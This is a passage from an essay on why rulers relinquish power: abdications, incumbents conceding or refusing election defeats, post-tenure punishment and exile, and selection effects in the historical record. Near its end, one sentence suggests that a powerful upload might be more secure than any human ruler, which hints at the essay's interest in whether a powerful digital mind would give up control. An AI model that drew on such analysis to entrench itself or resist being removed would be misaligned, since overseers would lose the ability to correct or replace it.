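| Maximian | Pressure from Diocletian | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Tried twice |
| Murad II | Fatigue, installing an heir | Yes | Yes | No | Returned when asked |
| Charles V | Illness, dividing his inheritance | Yes | Yes | Mostly | None |
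| Christina | Religion, avoiding marriage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Claimed the succession in 1660 |
| Shirakawa | Controlling the succession | Yes | Yes | No | Never stopped ruling |
| Bhutan's fourth king | A different political order | Yes | Yes | Apparently | None |
| Senghor | Age, orderly succession | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Nyerere | Orderly succession | Yes | Yes | Partly | None |
| Ahidjo | Health | Probably | Unclear | No | Tried to rule through the party |
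| Nazarbayev | Managing the succession | Probably | Probably | No | Lost his remaining posts |
| Taiwan's ruling party | Expected to win elections | Probably | Probably | No | Lost in 2000, won again in 2008 |

Christina, Senghor and Bhutan's fourth king pass all three tests. Diocletian also passes if Lactantius was wrong that Galerius forced him to abdicate, and Charles V passes if his letters from Yuste were only advice.

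Passing the tests doesn't show why a ruler left. Christina wanted a life she couldn't have as queen of Sweden, and Senghor was old and had a literary career to return to. The king of Bhutan is the strongest example of restraint, because he was healthy, popular and under little pressure, and he made it harder for his heirs to have as much power as he had.

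## Leaders who accepted electoral defeat

The political scientist Adam Przeworski argues in *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?* that self-interest is enough to explain why incumbents who lose elections leave office, and that cultural explanations are highly unlikely. If he is right, an ordinary concession reveals little about the person who makes it. Most of the record fits his view, but a few defeated incumbents conceded when they seem to have had a fair chance of staying in power.

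### Why losers comply

Przeworski argues in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* that the mere prospect of a change of government can keep the peace. If a coin toss decided who governed, the losing side might still leave peacefully, because it could win the next toss, while fighting would be destructive and might fail. A vote, unlike a coin toss, also shows the loser how much support each side has. If supporters on each side are about equally able to fight, a loser who was heavily defeated can infer that he would probably be outnumbered in a war.

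Suppose a term in office is worth 100 to a president and a term in opposition is worth nothing. He has just lost, and there will be one more election. Let b be his chance of winning it if he leaves quietly. If he fights instead, he has a chance w of success, which would give him both terms, worth 200. If the fight fails, he gets neither. Fighting costs him C whatever happens. He concedes when

100b + C > 200w

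If C is 40 and b is 0.4, the left-hand side is 80, so he concedes unless his chance of winning the fight is above 40%. If he expects the new government to ban his party, b falls to zero and the threshold drops to 20%. If he also expects to go to prison unless he fights and wins, and he values prison at −150, the threshold drops to about 11%.

Fear of what comes after defeat can matter more than the odds of winning the fight. In *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, Przeworski (2014) recalls that when he told a Polish communist reformer that his regime would lose a competitive election, the man replied that the important thing was what they would lose.

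The value of office also matters. If each term is worth 200 instead of 100, and b and C keep their original values, the president fights at anything above 30% instead of 40%. Very low stakes can also cause trouble, according to a model by Przeworski and two colleagues, because the winner may not think it worth resisting a loser who claims victory.

Even if self-interest is enough to explain why leaders accept defeat, other things may also contribute. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses?* quotes Przeworski's own definition of a secure democracy as one where "no one can imagine acting outside the democratic institutions". People who can't imagine resisting aren't weighing whether it would benefit them, though they may have learned the habit of complying because their predecessors found that resistance wasn't worth it.

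### The first turnover is the hardest

Przeworski's 2014 article draws on about 3,000 elections since 1788. As of 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never transferred power peacefully between parties through an election. In countries that had, the first transfer took nine elections on average, the second another 3.4 and the third another 2.3. Incumbents seldom lost early elections, and those who lost often refused to leave office.

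Przeworski explains this by trust. The first ruler to yield office can't know what his opponents will do to him. The next one has at least seen the other side give up power. But the safety of most earlier losers can mislead him, Przeworski points out in his longer 2015 article, *Acquiring The Habit of Changing Governments Through Elections*, because only rulers who expected to be safe risked losing.

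The first turnover between parties came in the United States in 1801, and it nearly failed. President John Adams came third in the electoral vote, behind Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr. Jefferson and Burr tied, although their party had meant Burr to be vice president, so the House of Representatives had to choose between them. Adams's party, the Federalists, had enough votes to block Jefferson for 35 ballots. Some Federalists talked of prolonging the deadlock until Adams's term ended and then installing one of their own as acting president. The governors of Pennsylvania and Virginia got their militias ready. James Bayard, a Federalist who was Delaware's only representative, then stopped opposing Jefferson, who won on the 36th ballot.

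Adams's allies could have delayed Jefferson's presidency for longer, but most wanted Burr to be president, and hardly any were trying to keep Adams in office. Congress had also disbanded most of the recently enlarged army the summer before. Adams spent his last weeks appointing Federalist judges, then left Washington before dawn on inauguration day. He deserves credit for staying out of his party's schemes, but he had little chance of remaining president.

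*The US 2020 Election and Learning from History* (Przeworski 2021) divides each country's history into spells of regular elections. A spell ends with a coup, a civil war or another major breach of the constitution. The shares below come from the paper's counts.

| Turnovers so far in the spell | Spells that got this far | Spells that then broke down | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 423 | 214 | 51% |
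| 1 | 156 | 26 | 17% |
| 2 | 102 | 13 | 13% |
| 3 | 72 | 5 | 7% |
| 4 | 42 | 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 28 | 1 | 4% |
| 6 | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| More than 6 | 18 | 0 | 0% |

The table may overstate the strength of the habit. Countries that were going to be stable anyway accumulate turnovers, so they make up a growing share of the later rows. Przeworski also ran a regression that accounts for income and for how long elections had gone on. In that regression, each past turnover lowered the chance of a breakdown by about 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error that almost included zero. The last row contains only 18 spells, and if the true breakdown rate for such spells were 15%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no breakdowns among them.

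Przeworski's model put the odds of a constitutional breakdown in the United States in 2020 at about one in a billion. The number is so small because it extends a fitted curve into a region with almost no recorded failures. The breakdown did not happen, but the defeated president refused to concede. Before that, the governing party had lost and left peacefully 22 times since 1800. Przeworski found no similar refusal in any rich, long-established democracy and called it an anomaly. He suspects polarisation raised the stakes, though his data don't measure it.

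### The people a defeated incumbent needs

The formula treats the loser as deciding for his whole side, but in practice he can't overturn the result alone. He needs officials to change or withhold the count, judges to approve, allies in the legislature to vote for it, and soldiers or police to deal with the crowds. If each of these four groups had a 70% chance of helping, and they decided independently, all four would help only 24% of the time. But the groups watch one another, so one public refusal can persuade the rest that the attempt will fail, and one public show of loyalty can have the opposite effect.

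Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military ruler, lost the plebiscite of 5 October 1988, in which about 55% of voters rejected giving him eight more years as president. That evening his government released partial counts that showed him ahead, and then almost nothing more, but the opposition had its own count. After midnight the heads of the navy, air force and police, who sat with an army general on the ruling junta, arrived at the presidential palace. On the way in, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that Pinochet seemed to have lost.

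By Matthei's later account, the government then presented a document that would have given Pinochet emergency powers. Matthei and the navy and police chiefs refused to sign it. Pinochet still had the army, by far the largest force, but he would have had to use it against the other services and in violation of a constitution he had written himself.

The commanders had less to lose from accepting the result than Pinochet did. The constitution gave the armed forces a protected position whoever won, and the political right, with more than 40% of the vote, could expect to do well in later elections. Stopping him was therefore compatible with their self-interest. Pinochet did not show restraint on the night of the plebiscite. He remained president until March 1990, as the constitution allowed, and kept a good deal of power afterward as commander of the army until 1998.

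Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil seems to have met a similar refusal after he narrowly lost the October 2022 election. The commanders of the army and air force testified that he had discussed a draft decree to overturn the result and that they would not support it. Prosecutors said the navy commander had offered his troops. In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup.

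Donald Trump needed the cooperation of many people to stay in office after he lost the 2020 election by seven million votes. He and his supporters filed more than 60 lawsuits, and judges, including some he had appointed, rejected nearly all of them. He asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse the state's result, and Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, refused. Republican leaders in the Michigan and Arizona legislatures declined to replace their states' electors. When Trump considered appointing an acting attorney general who would support his claims, senior Justice Department officials told him they would resign if he did.

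Vice President Mike Pence presided over the count of electoral votes on 6 January 2021. Trump wanted him to reject or delay some of them, but Pence said he had no authority to do so. A crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, and that night 147 Republican members of Congress still voted to reject results from at least one state. Trump left office on 20 January without conceding defeat.

Trump probably had a poor chance of success even with Pence's help, because Democrats controlled the House and nothing suggests that the armed forces would have kept him in office. In the formula, a low w should have led him to concede unless C was low too. In hindsight, C seems to have been low, since he survived a second impeachment trial, remained the most popular figure in his party and won the presidency again in 2024. A future loser could conclude that a failed refusal to concede doesn't ruin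 his chance of returning to office.

### Kaunda and Jonathan

Some incumbents concede without anyone having to refuse to help them stay in power. Kenneth Kaunda had governed Zambia since independence in 1964, and his party had been the only legal one since the early 1970s. Under pressure from riots over food prices and a growing opposition movement, he agreed to hold multiparty elections two years before an election was due. On 31 October 1991 Frederick Chiluba, a trade union leader, beat him by about three to one. Kaunda accepted the result and left office within days.

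Kaunda had some means of resisting defeat. A state of emergency that allowed detention without trial was still in force, and he had appointed the heads of the army, the police and the state broadcaster. But in mid-1990 a junior officer had seized the radio station and announced a coup, and crowds in Lusaka celebrated before loyal troops arrested the officer. Kaunda could see how few people would fight for him. Foreign observers, including the former American president Jimmy Carter, had also made their own estimate of the vote, so a false result would have been hard to sustain. A purely selfish ruler might well have left too. Kaunda's decision to allow an early election is better evidence of restraint, although he seems to have expected to win.

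Goodluck Jonathan faced a harder choice in Nigeria, where no sitting president had ever lost an election. In February 2015 the heads of the security services said they couldn't protect voters on the planned date, and the electoral commission postponed the vote by six weeks. Many Nigerians suspected the delay was meant to help Jonathan. Some people in his party were also willing to obstruct the count. On 31 March, while the commission was announcing state results on live television, Godsday Orubebe, a former minister, took the floor and accused its chairman, Attahiru Jega, of bias. Jega let him finish and went on with the count.

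Jonathan phoned his opponent, Muhammadu Buhari, that afternoon and congratulated him before the commission declared a winner. Some of Jonathan's allies wanted him to contest the result. His early concession made it much harder for them to resist on his behalf. About 800 people had died in violence after Buhari lost the 2011 election, and a disputed result in 2015 could have led to worse violence.

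It is hard to know whether Jonathan could have stayed in power by refusing to concede. Buhari had won by about 2.6 million votes, and because he was a former general, Jonathan couldn't count on the whole army. The American and British governments had publicly warned against interference with the count. But the security services had already helped Jonathan delay the vote, his party controlled the federal government, and losing candidates in Nigeria often go to court for months. He could at least have tried to stay, but he chose to concede before the result was official.

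### Jammeh concedes, then changes his mind

Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia since a coup in 1994, lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow, a businessman. The next day he conceded on television and phoned Barrow to congratulate him. On 9 December, although the result had changed little, he rejected it and demanded a new election.

During that week, the electoral commission corrected an error in its totals, which cut Barrow's lead from about 51,000 votes to about 19,000 but did not change the winner. A leading member of Barrow's coalition also told the *Guardian* that Jammeh would be prosecuted within a year. In the formula, the threat of prison can lead a ruler to fight even if his chance of winning hasn't changed, because it lowers the odds he will accept. The correction gave Jammeh a pretext, and he may also have found out that the army was more loyal than he had thought.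 The timing fits a ruler who was willing to leave while he believed he would be safe, but it can't prove that this was his reason.

At first the army helped Jammeh. Its chief, Ousman Badjie, had accepted Barrow's victory but then sided with Jammeh, and soldiers occupied the electoral commission's offices. The legislature voted to extend Jammeh's term by 90 days. Jammeh also petitioned the Supreme Court, but it had too few judges to hear the case because it depended on judges from abroad.

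Jammeh's support then collapsed. Ministers resigned, and the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, prepared an invasion. Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal on 19 January 2017, and foreign troops crossed the border that day. Badjie had said that his men would not fight them. Jammeh flew into exile on 21 January. Historians who had only his speech of 2 December might well list him among the dictators who left gracefully.

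### Rejected results and recent defeats

International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2024* (2024) covers 221 national elections between May 2020 and April 2024. The organisation, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, found that a losing candidate or party had publicly rejected the result in 19.5% of them. Disputes went to court in the same share of elections, and opposition parties boycotted 11.3%.

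That 19.5% includes rejections by any losing party, however small, so it is not the rate at which incumbents refuse to leave. Only three of the 44 rejected results on the list appear to have been defeats for a sitting head of government: Peter Mutharika in Malawi in 2020, Tuilaepa Sailele Malielegaoi in Samoa in 2021, and Trump. All three left office. Tuilaepa held out the longest. On the day the new parliament was due to meet, his opponents found the building locked and took their oaths in a tent outside. He gave up two months later, when an appeal court ruled that the ceremony had been valid.

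The list also leaves out the most successful way to refuse defeat, which is to falsify the count and declare victory. In Belarus in 2020, President Alexander Lukashenko claimed 80% of the vote and used the police against mass protests. The election is on the list because his opponent, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, rejected the official result, so she counts as the loser who wouldn't concede. Brazil's 2022 election is listed under court challenges but not under rejected results, although Bolsonaro never clearly accepted his defeat.

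Many of the other rejections may be justified, and an opposition that protests because it was cheated doesn't show a lack of restraint. International IDEA found that experts rated disputed elections lower, and concluded that the disputes probably reflected real problems.

Incumbents have since had many chances to refuse to accept defeat. *Global democracy delivered change in 2024* (2025), by the consultancy Verisk Maplecroft, counted 33 countries with generally free and fair elections that voted in 2024. Only four of their governments emerged unchanged. Some of the other 29 only lost seats or changed leader, so fewer than 29 were defeated. The governing party lost the American election that year, and International IDEA's *The 2024 Global Elections Super-Cycle* describes the outcome as widely accepted.

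Botswana had its first change of ruling party in October 2024. The Botswana Democratic Party had governed for 58 years but kept only four seats in parliament. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before the count was complete. By Przeworski's account, a first turnover should be the hardest, but Botswana had a long record of orderly elections and Masisi had little hope of reversing such a defeat. DW (2025) reported that International IDEA had named Botswana as a country consistently improving the credibility of its elections, which suggests that officials there would have been hard to recruit for a fraud.

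In Malawi, President Lazarus Chakwera conceded in September 2025, shortly before officials announced that he had lost by a wide margin to his predecessor, Mutharika. The courts had annulled Mutharika's previous victory because of irregularities, and Chakwera won the rerun in 2020. Mutharika complained bitterly about the rerun, but he left office and won it back five years later. In Ghana, John Mahama regained the presidency in the December 2024 election, eight years after losing it. Later victories like these make b greater than zero, and other losers in the region can see them.

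Viktor Orbán conceded on election night in April 2026 after sixteen years in a row as Hungary's prime minister. He had more allies who might have helped him stay in power than Masisi or Chakwera did, because his party had filled the courts, the prosecution service and much of the media with them. He also had more to fear from losing, since Péter Magyar's party won the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. But the size of the defeat left little to dispute, and Hungary's membership of the European Union meant that open defiance would have had serious consequences.

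Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela refused to accept defeat in the election of July 2024. The electoral authority declared him the winner without publishing detailed results. The opposition collected tally sheets from most polling stations, which showed that Edmundo González had beaten him by about two to one. The supreme court and the army commanders also supported Maduro, and González went into exile. Maduro kept power until American forces seized him in January 2026.

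Nobody seems to have a good count showing whether refusals to accept defeat are becoming more common. Kevin Casas-Zamora, who heads International IDEA, spoke in September 2026 of an "epidemic" of denying election results that began with Trump, according to Știrile ProTV's *Democrația din SUA, la cel mai scăzut nivel*. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) found more countries declining than improving for the eleventh year running. Przeworski is less worried. He told Gultasli in *Professor Przeworski* that there was no worldwide crisis and that serious violations of democratic rules eventually meet resistance. Both views could be right, because losers could become more willing to reject results while officials and soldiers remained unwilling to help them.

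Threats against losers may matter more than Trump's example. Freedom House's *Democracy Survived the Year of Elections* notes that several campaigns in 2024 promised to punish opponents. Georgia's ruling party, for instance, said that if it won a large enough majority, it would use it against the main opposition movement. Such promises lower b for the opposition, and they also give the ruling party reason to expect similar treatment if it ever loses to people it has tried to outlaw.

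### How much a concession shows

When refusing to accept defeat would almost certainly fail, as in a secure democracy, a concession is very weak evidence of restraint. Suppose that 98% of restrained losers and 90% of unrestrained ones would concede in that position. A concession then raises the odds that a loser is restrained by a factor of only about 1.09. A refusal is rarer but much more informative, because it cuts those odds to a fifth.

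A concession reveals more about a leader when refusing to leave might have worked, but few of the losers described here clearly had that chance. Adams and Masisi had almost no way to stay. Kaunda and Orbán had more options, but they lost so heavily that refusing would have been dangerous. Pinochet wanted to stay and couldn't get the help he needed. Jonathan is the best example of restraint among them, though he may also have feared a war he would lose.

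Some of the soldiers and officials who refused to help also gave something up. Pence was Trump's running mate, so counting the votes ended his own time in office. He also had selfish reasons to refuse, since the scheme was probably illegal and would probably have failed. But Trump had the same information about its chances and wanted to go ahead, which is some evidence that the two men differed in more than their circumstances.

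## What happens to rulers after they leave

A ruler thinking of resigning has to guess what his successors will do to him. Political scientists call this treatment his post-tenure fate. The earlier decision rule assumed that retirement was safe and gave it a fixed value, but some rulers have been exiled, imprisoned or executed by firing squad after leaving office.

Archigos, the dataset of leaders since 1875, includes what happened to each leader in the year after losing office. Goemans and colleagues stopped at one year so that they could attribute any punishment to what the leader had done in power. They recorded only each leader's worst punishment, and counted house arrest as prison and refuge in a foreign embassy as exile.

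| How the leader left | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exit | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregular exit | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

The last two rows show what a ruler risks by staying and losing. The first row is closer to the risk of retiring, but it includes many prime ministers from stable democracies who were never in danger.

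Debs and Goemans found in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that democratic leaders fare better than dictators after losing office. They argue that this makes democratic leaders readier to compromise in a war, since they might lose office over an unpopular peace but would probably keep their freedom. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) cites later work by Abel Escribà-Folch, who found that punishment falls mainly on military rulers and on dictators whose regimes depend on them personally.

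In Haiti, 64% of former leaders were punished in some way. Between December 1908 and July 1915, eight presidents in a row ended in exile, prison or death, and a mob tore the last of them to pieces. Goemans and colleagues suggest that people still wanted the job because it could make them rich, and because a politician out of power was in danger from whoever held it.

### When retirement isn't safe

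Let r be the chance that retirement ends as badly as overthrow. With the other symbols as before, a self-interested ruler now leaves when

(1 − r) × R + r × O > p × S + (1 − p) × O

In the first example, a ruler with a 90% chance of keeping power left office because retirement was worth 80 to him and trying to stay was worth 70. If retirement carries a 10% risk of ruin, valued at −200, its expected value falls to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−200) = 52, so he stays, even though he likes power no more than before.

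A much smaller risk would also keep him in office. Safe retirement is worth only 10 more to him than trying to stay, and ruin is worth 280 less than safe retirement, so he does better by trying to stay if the risk of ruin after leaving is above 10/280, or about 3.6%. Even among leaders who left by the rules, about 7% suffered some punishment within a year.

### What became of exiles

Exile makes up most of that 7%, and it doesn't always ruin the leaders who go through it. *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa, 2022) followed 91 leaders who went into exile after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014. Of these, 53 went home, after an average of about six and a half years and usually with their government's permission. Among those who returned, 58% regained a public office and a further 19% became head of state again. Prosecutors at home brought cases against about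 a third of the 91, while 18% received an amnesty. Assassins killed only two of those who died abroad, Juan José Torres of Bolivia and Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua.

Some exiles were miserable. A civil war drove Pascal Lissouba from the Republic of the Congo in 1997, and he spent more than 22 years longing to go home before he died in France. Others might have been better off staying away. João Bernardo Vieira of Guinea-Bissau returned from Portugal in 2005 and won the presidency, but soldiers killed him in 2009.

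If exile is often bearable, both retirement and overthrow are safer than they first appear. Suppose exile is worth 40 to a ruler, half as much as retirement at home, while prison and death are still worth −200. At the rates of exile, prison and death that Archigos records after regular exits, retirement is then worth about 72. If an overthrown ruler who escapes punishment is as well off as one who retired, the average value of overthrow rises from −200 to about −44. A ruler with a 90% chance of holding on would stay, because trying to stay is worth about 86 to him. He would leave only if his chance fell below about 81%. The prospect of a comfortable exile can therefore persuade a ruler in trouble to leave while encouraging a more secure one to try to stay.

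### Why promises of safety are hard to believe

An opposition that wants a dictator to leave has a strong reason to promise him safety, but much less reason to keep the promise once he has gone. Albertus and Menaldo call this a commitment problem. Democracy can make the problem worse, because voters may elect people who never agreed to the promise. Argentina's last military ruler, Reynaldo Bignone, issued an amnesty for the armed forces shortly before the election of October 1983. The new Congress annulled it in December, and a judge ordered Bignone's arrest the next month.

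In a model by Debs (2010), a dictator also can't convincingly promise never to use force against the people who overthrow him, so they may kill him. The greater his capacity for violence, the more likely he is to die once he falls. Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* (2017) summarises why Debs thinks democracy is safer for a fallen dictator. An elected government would lose popularity by killing him, and he has less chance of threatening it. A general who expects to fall may therefore prefer elections to a coup by another general.

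Albertus and Menaldo looked for a way around the opposition's commitment problem in 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. In 19 of them (17%), the last ruler before democracy suffered exile, prison or death within a year. In 54 cases the new democracy inherited a constitution written under the dictatorship. Five of those 54 rulers were punished (9%), compared with 14 of the other 59 (24%). The paper gives these rates as 4% and 12%, but those are shares of all 113 cases.

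An inherited constitution can protect a former ruler even when most voters dislike that constitution, because changing it takes a broad coalition, which is hard to assemble. An attack on it also gives the army and the old elite a clear signal to resist together. If a government ignores the parts it dislikes, other people may ignore the rest.

In the decision rule, retirement is worth about 54 with an inherited constitution, when the risk of ruin is 9%, and about 14 without one, when the risk is 24%. Trying to stay is worth 40 to a ruler with an 80% chance of holding on, so he would leave only with an inherited constitution. The constitution may not explain all of the difference in punishment, since rulers strong enough to impose one might have been safe anyway. To allow for this, Albertus and Menaldo used the strength of the state and the legislature before the transition to predict which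 dictatorships could impose a constitution, and still found a protective effect. But strong states and legislatures might protect former rulers in other ways.

Former rulers are protected partly by leaving the old regime with some of its power. A ruler who gives up this remaining power is a better example of restraint but has less protection. Augusto Pinochet kept command of the Chilean army until March 1998, and British police arrested him in London that October.

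Boris Yeltsin relied on a successor he had chosen. He resigned as president of Russia on 31 December 1999, and the same day Vladimir Putin, now acting president, signed a decree that gave former presidents immunity from prosecution. In his memoirs, quoted in Baturo's *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders*, Yeltsin says he gave Mikhail Gorbachev a state residence for life and a large complex of buildings for his foundation, to show that a former Russian leader could live in peace. This account is too generous to Yeltsin, because his government took back most of that property in 1992 after Gorbachev criticised him.

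Putin honored the deal, and Yeltsin died in 2007 without facing a trial. But Yeltsin was ill and unpopular when he left, with only months left in his last permitted term. The immunity made it safer for him to go a little early, which is a much smaller effect than persuading a secure ruler to give up years of power.

### Later careers and the Ibrahim Prize

A ruler may also stay because he has nothing else to do. Baturo traced the later careers of 1,171 leaders who held office between 1960 and 2010. Among those who avoided exile and prison, almost half remained in politics and nearly a third retired completely. Smaller groups went into charities, universities, business, public service or international organisations. Outside the West, the share who found a new role rose from about 40% in the 1960s to about 70% more recently.

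Baturo argues that rulers leave more easily when they see former rulers doing well. In developing countries, leaders who left by the rules had seen on average 49% of their predecessors go on to good careers, while leaders who were forced out had seen only 25%. Abdou Diouf of Senegal, who accepted defeat in 2000, had watched Léopold Senghor flourish in retirement and went on to lead the international organisation of French-speaking countries.

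The comparison can't show that these examples changed anyone's mind, because a country where the law works will tend both to protect its former leaders and to replace its current ones peacefully. Even so, Baturo's account of Nigeria makes Goodluck Jonathan's concession in 2015 look a little less remarkable. Nigeria had plenty of former rulers who were rich, active in politics and running their own businesses, including Muhammadu Buhari, who beat Jonathan.

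The businessman Mo Ibrahim tried to improve rulers' retirement with a cash prize. It pays $5 million over ten years to a former African leader who won office democratically, governed well and left when the constitution required. From 2007 to 2020, the judges chose six winners and made no award in eight of the 14 years.

The eight years without an award may have protected the prize's reputation, but they also mean that a president can't count on winning. Five million dollars is not much to a ruler who can steal far more by staying, and a ruler who has killed his opponents wouldn't qualify. The prize therefore most benefits leaders who had little to fear from retirement and might well have left without it.

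### Exile and the international courts

Exile used to be open to rulers with terrible records. Krcmaric calls it a "golden parachute" in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018). Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera, and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia. Foreign governments offered refuge because it could end a crisis with little effort.

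International prosecution has made offers of asylum less reliable. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, when rebels were close to taking his capital. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison for crimes in neighbouring Sierra Leone.

*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric, 2018) compares leaders who presided over atrocities with leaders who did not. The two groups once went into exile at almost the same rate, but those responsible for atrocities are now about six times less likely to flee abroad. A loss of confidence in exile fits this change better than a greater love of power, which would have kept more of them at home in the earlier period too.

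The threat of trial creates what Krcmaric calls a justice dilemma. The threat should deter some leaders from committing atrocities, since they know they would lose their safe exit. But it gives leaders who have already committed atrocities more reason to keep fighting.

Kubota and colleagues found no sign that the human rights records of exiled leaders had improved since the late 1990s. This counts somewhat against Krcmaric, because the average record should have improved if the worst offenders had stopped fleeing. But the study covers only leaders who went into exile, so it can't show how many abusive rulers stayed at home. It also used a general scale of abuse instead of counting atrocities.

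Exile is still possible for a ruler with a powerful friend. Bashar al-Assad of Syria resisted invitations to seek asylum early in the civil war, but fled to Russia when rebels reached Damascus in December 2024. Krcmaric recalls in *I'll Be Back?* that the American national security adviser John Bolton hoped Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela would retire to a beach far away. Maduro risked staying and ended up in American custody.

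### Whether dictators cannot retire or don't want to

Few dictators retire, perhaps because they have made too many enemies, as Diocletian supposedly protested. But sceptics argue that few rulers who allowed democracy suffered for it. A dictator could bargain for a safe retirement in exchange for elections, so if he stays, he probably wants to stay.

Most rulers who leave office in a transition to democracy escape punishment, at least at first. Goemans and colleagues list the outgoing rulers in 56 such transitions between 1974 and 2004. Sixteen went into exile or prison within a year, while 34 suffered no punishment. Some of the 16 had not chosen democracy, such as Manuel Noriega of Panama, whom American troops captured. A ruler who opens his regime voluntarily therefore probably faces a risk lower than 16 in 56.

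But the exceptions include rulers who handed over power, such as Bignone and Hastings Banda of Malawi. Banda accepted defeat in the 1994 election and was under house arrest on a murder charge within a year, though a court acquitted him. A one-year limit also excludes later trials. Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea left office in 1988 and counts as unpunished, but a court sentenced him to death in 1996, and he remained in prison until he was pardoned the following year. Kenan Evren, who led Turkey's 1980 coup and later allowed elections, received a life sentence in 2014, when he was 96.

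The more serious problem for the sceptics is a selection effect. Rulers who left may have been the ones who expected to be safe. Suppose half of all dictators would face a 5% risk of ruin after retiring and the other half a 60% risk, and that each has an 80% chance of keeping power if they try to stay. Trying to stay is worth 40 to all of them. Retiring is worth 66 to the first group and −88 to the second, so only the first group retires. An observer would see 5% of retired dictators come to ruin, although the average risk would be 32.5% if all dictators retired.

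This selection effect is weaker if Treisman is right that most transitions began with a ruler's mistake. A ruler who opens his regime because he expects to win may not have checked whether he would be safe if he lost. If most such rulers went unpunished, leaving may be safer than dictators suppose. But many of these rulers could have fought on after discovering their mistake, so those who accepted defeat may still have been the ones who felt safer.

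Rulers' behavior after leaving office is some evidence that many want power for its own sake. The chapter *"Recycled Dictators" and Elections in Latin America* describes Hugo Banzer, Bolivia's dictator from 1971 to 1978, who stood for president four times under the new democracy before he returned to power. Most of the exiles who went home also took another public office, although private life might have been safer.

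Krcmaric's results are the best evidence that fear matters too, because rulers responsible for atrocities became less willing to flee when exile became less safe. But most rulers who consider fleeing are already in trouble. The ruler in the earlier example, who had a 99% chance of keeping power, would stay even if nobody could harm him in retirement. A guarantee of safety can persuade a frightened ruler to leave, but a ruler who is secure in power needs some other reason, and an upload with great power might be more secure than any of these rulers.

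## Character or circumstance

It is hard to isolate the role of character in a ruler's decision to give up power, even when he was secure and character is the obvious explanation. The rulers we know about differed in their circumstances as well as their personalities, and they aren't a representative sample of rulers, still less of people.

### Who gets power, and who is remembered

In most political systems a person has to want power to get it. *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2017) tested whether people want it for its own sake. In the game, power meant deciding another player's payoff and brought the holder no other benefit, yet a substantial fraction of players accepted lower pay to have it. *Allure of Power* (2025) describes varying a fixed fee between rounds to find out how much each player would pay for power, up to $16.30. Every player made decisions, but chance determined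 whose decisions counted, and the players never found out whose did.

If people with a taste for power compete harder for it, they will be overrepresented among rulers. If one in five people had this taste and were ten times as likely as others to become rulers, about 71% of rulers would have it. People whom others see as assertive also tend to become leaders, according to earlier findings cited by Rau et al. (2019). The historical record therefore probably understates how willing an average person would be to give up power.

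Hereditary monarchs are a partial exception to the pattern of rulers seeking power, because they don't have to compete for the throne. Charles V, Christina of Sweden and Bhutan's fourth king all inherited theirs. But Sulla fought a civil war for supreme power and still resigned, so seeking power doesn't rule out giving it up.

Fame distorts the record in the other direction. Suppose 1,000 rulers could have stayed in power and 50 of them left. If people remember half of those who left but only one in fifty of those who stayed, they will remember 25 who left and 19 who stayed, and may conclude that most rulers can give up power, when only 5% did. Fame can also hide restraint. Few people can name any Roman dictator who resigned except Cincinnatus and Sulla, because resigning was normal. The survey of presidents at their term limits largely avoids this problem because it was meant to count every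 case, famous or not.

Some rulers may also have received emergency power because other people already thought them restrained. Roman consuls usually appointed former consuls as dictators, so they could judge how these men had behaved in high office. Washington sat in the Continental Congress before it gave him command of the army in 1775, so its members had seen how he behaved in an elected body. If such choices were careful, the good results are partly due to the people who chose, and these cases are a poor guide to what someone would do with power if nobody had vetted him first.

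Being chosen may also change how a person behaves. In Gaudeul and Keser's *The Social Preferences of democratically elected decision makers*, participants made investment decisions for others. Those the group elected were generally more altruistic than those the experimenters picked at random or by ability. Gaudeul and Keser attribute this to a democratic norm, which suggests that some of the restraint that seems to earn people trust can instead result from being trusted.

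An experiment can separate the effect of being chosen from the effect of having power. In *Building the Leviathan*, 350 people played 20 rounds of a game in groups of five. In some groups, members could transfer their power to punish to one another. Each of these groups was matched with another in which the same transfers happened automatically, so each member had the same power as a counterpart in the first group, but the members hadn't chosen who held it. Historians can't compare Rome's dictators with the same men appointed by lot.

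Competition for power makes people look worse in the historical record than they are on average, while fame and careful appointment make them look better. Nobody has measured these effects, so it isn't clear which is largest.

### Comparing rulers

A historian can try to hold circumstances fixed by comparing rulers in similar positions. Nelson Mandela and Robert Mugabe each spent more than ten years in prison for opposing white minority rule, then led a dominant party into government. Mandela became president of South Africa in 1994 and left in 1999 after one term, although the constitution allowed two. Mugabe ran Zimbabwe from 1980 until soldiers forced him out in 2017.

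The contrast between Mandela and Mugabe suggests that their similar histories and positions didn't determine what they did. But Mandela was 75 when he took office and Mugabe was 56. South Africa's constitution limited presidents to two terms, while Zimbabwe's set no limit until 2013. Mandela's party also had a stronger tradition of collective leadership. These differences would have made leaving easier for Mandela even if the two men had been equally fond of power.

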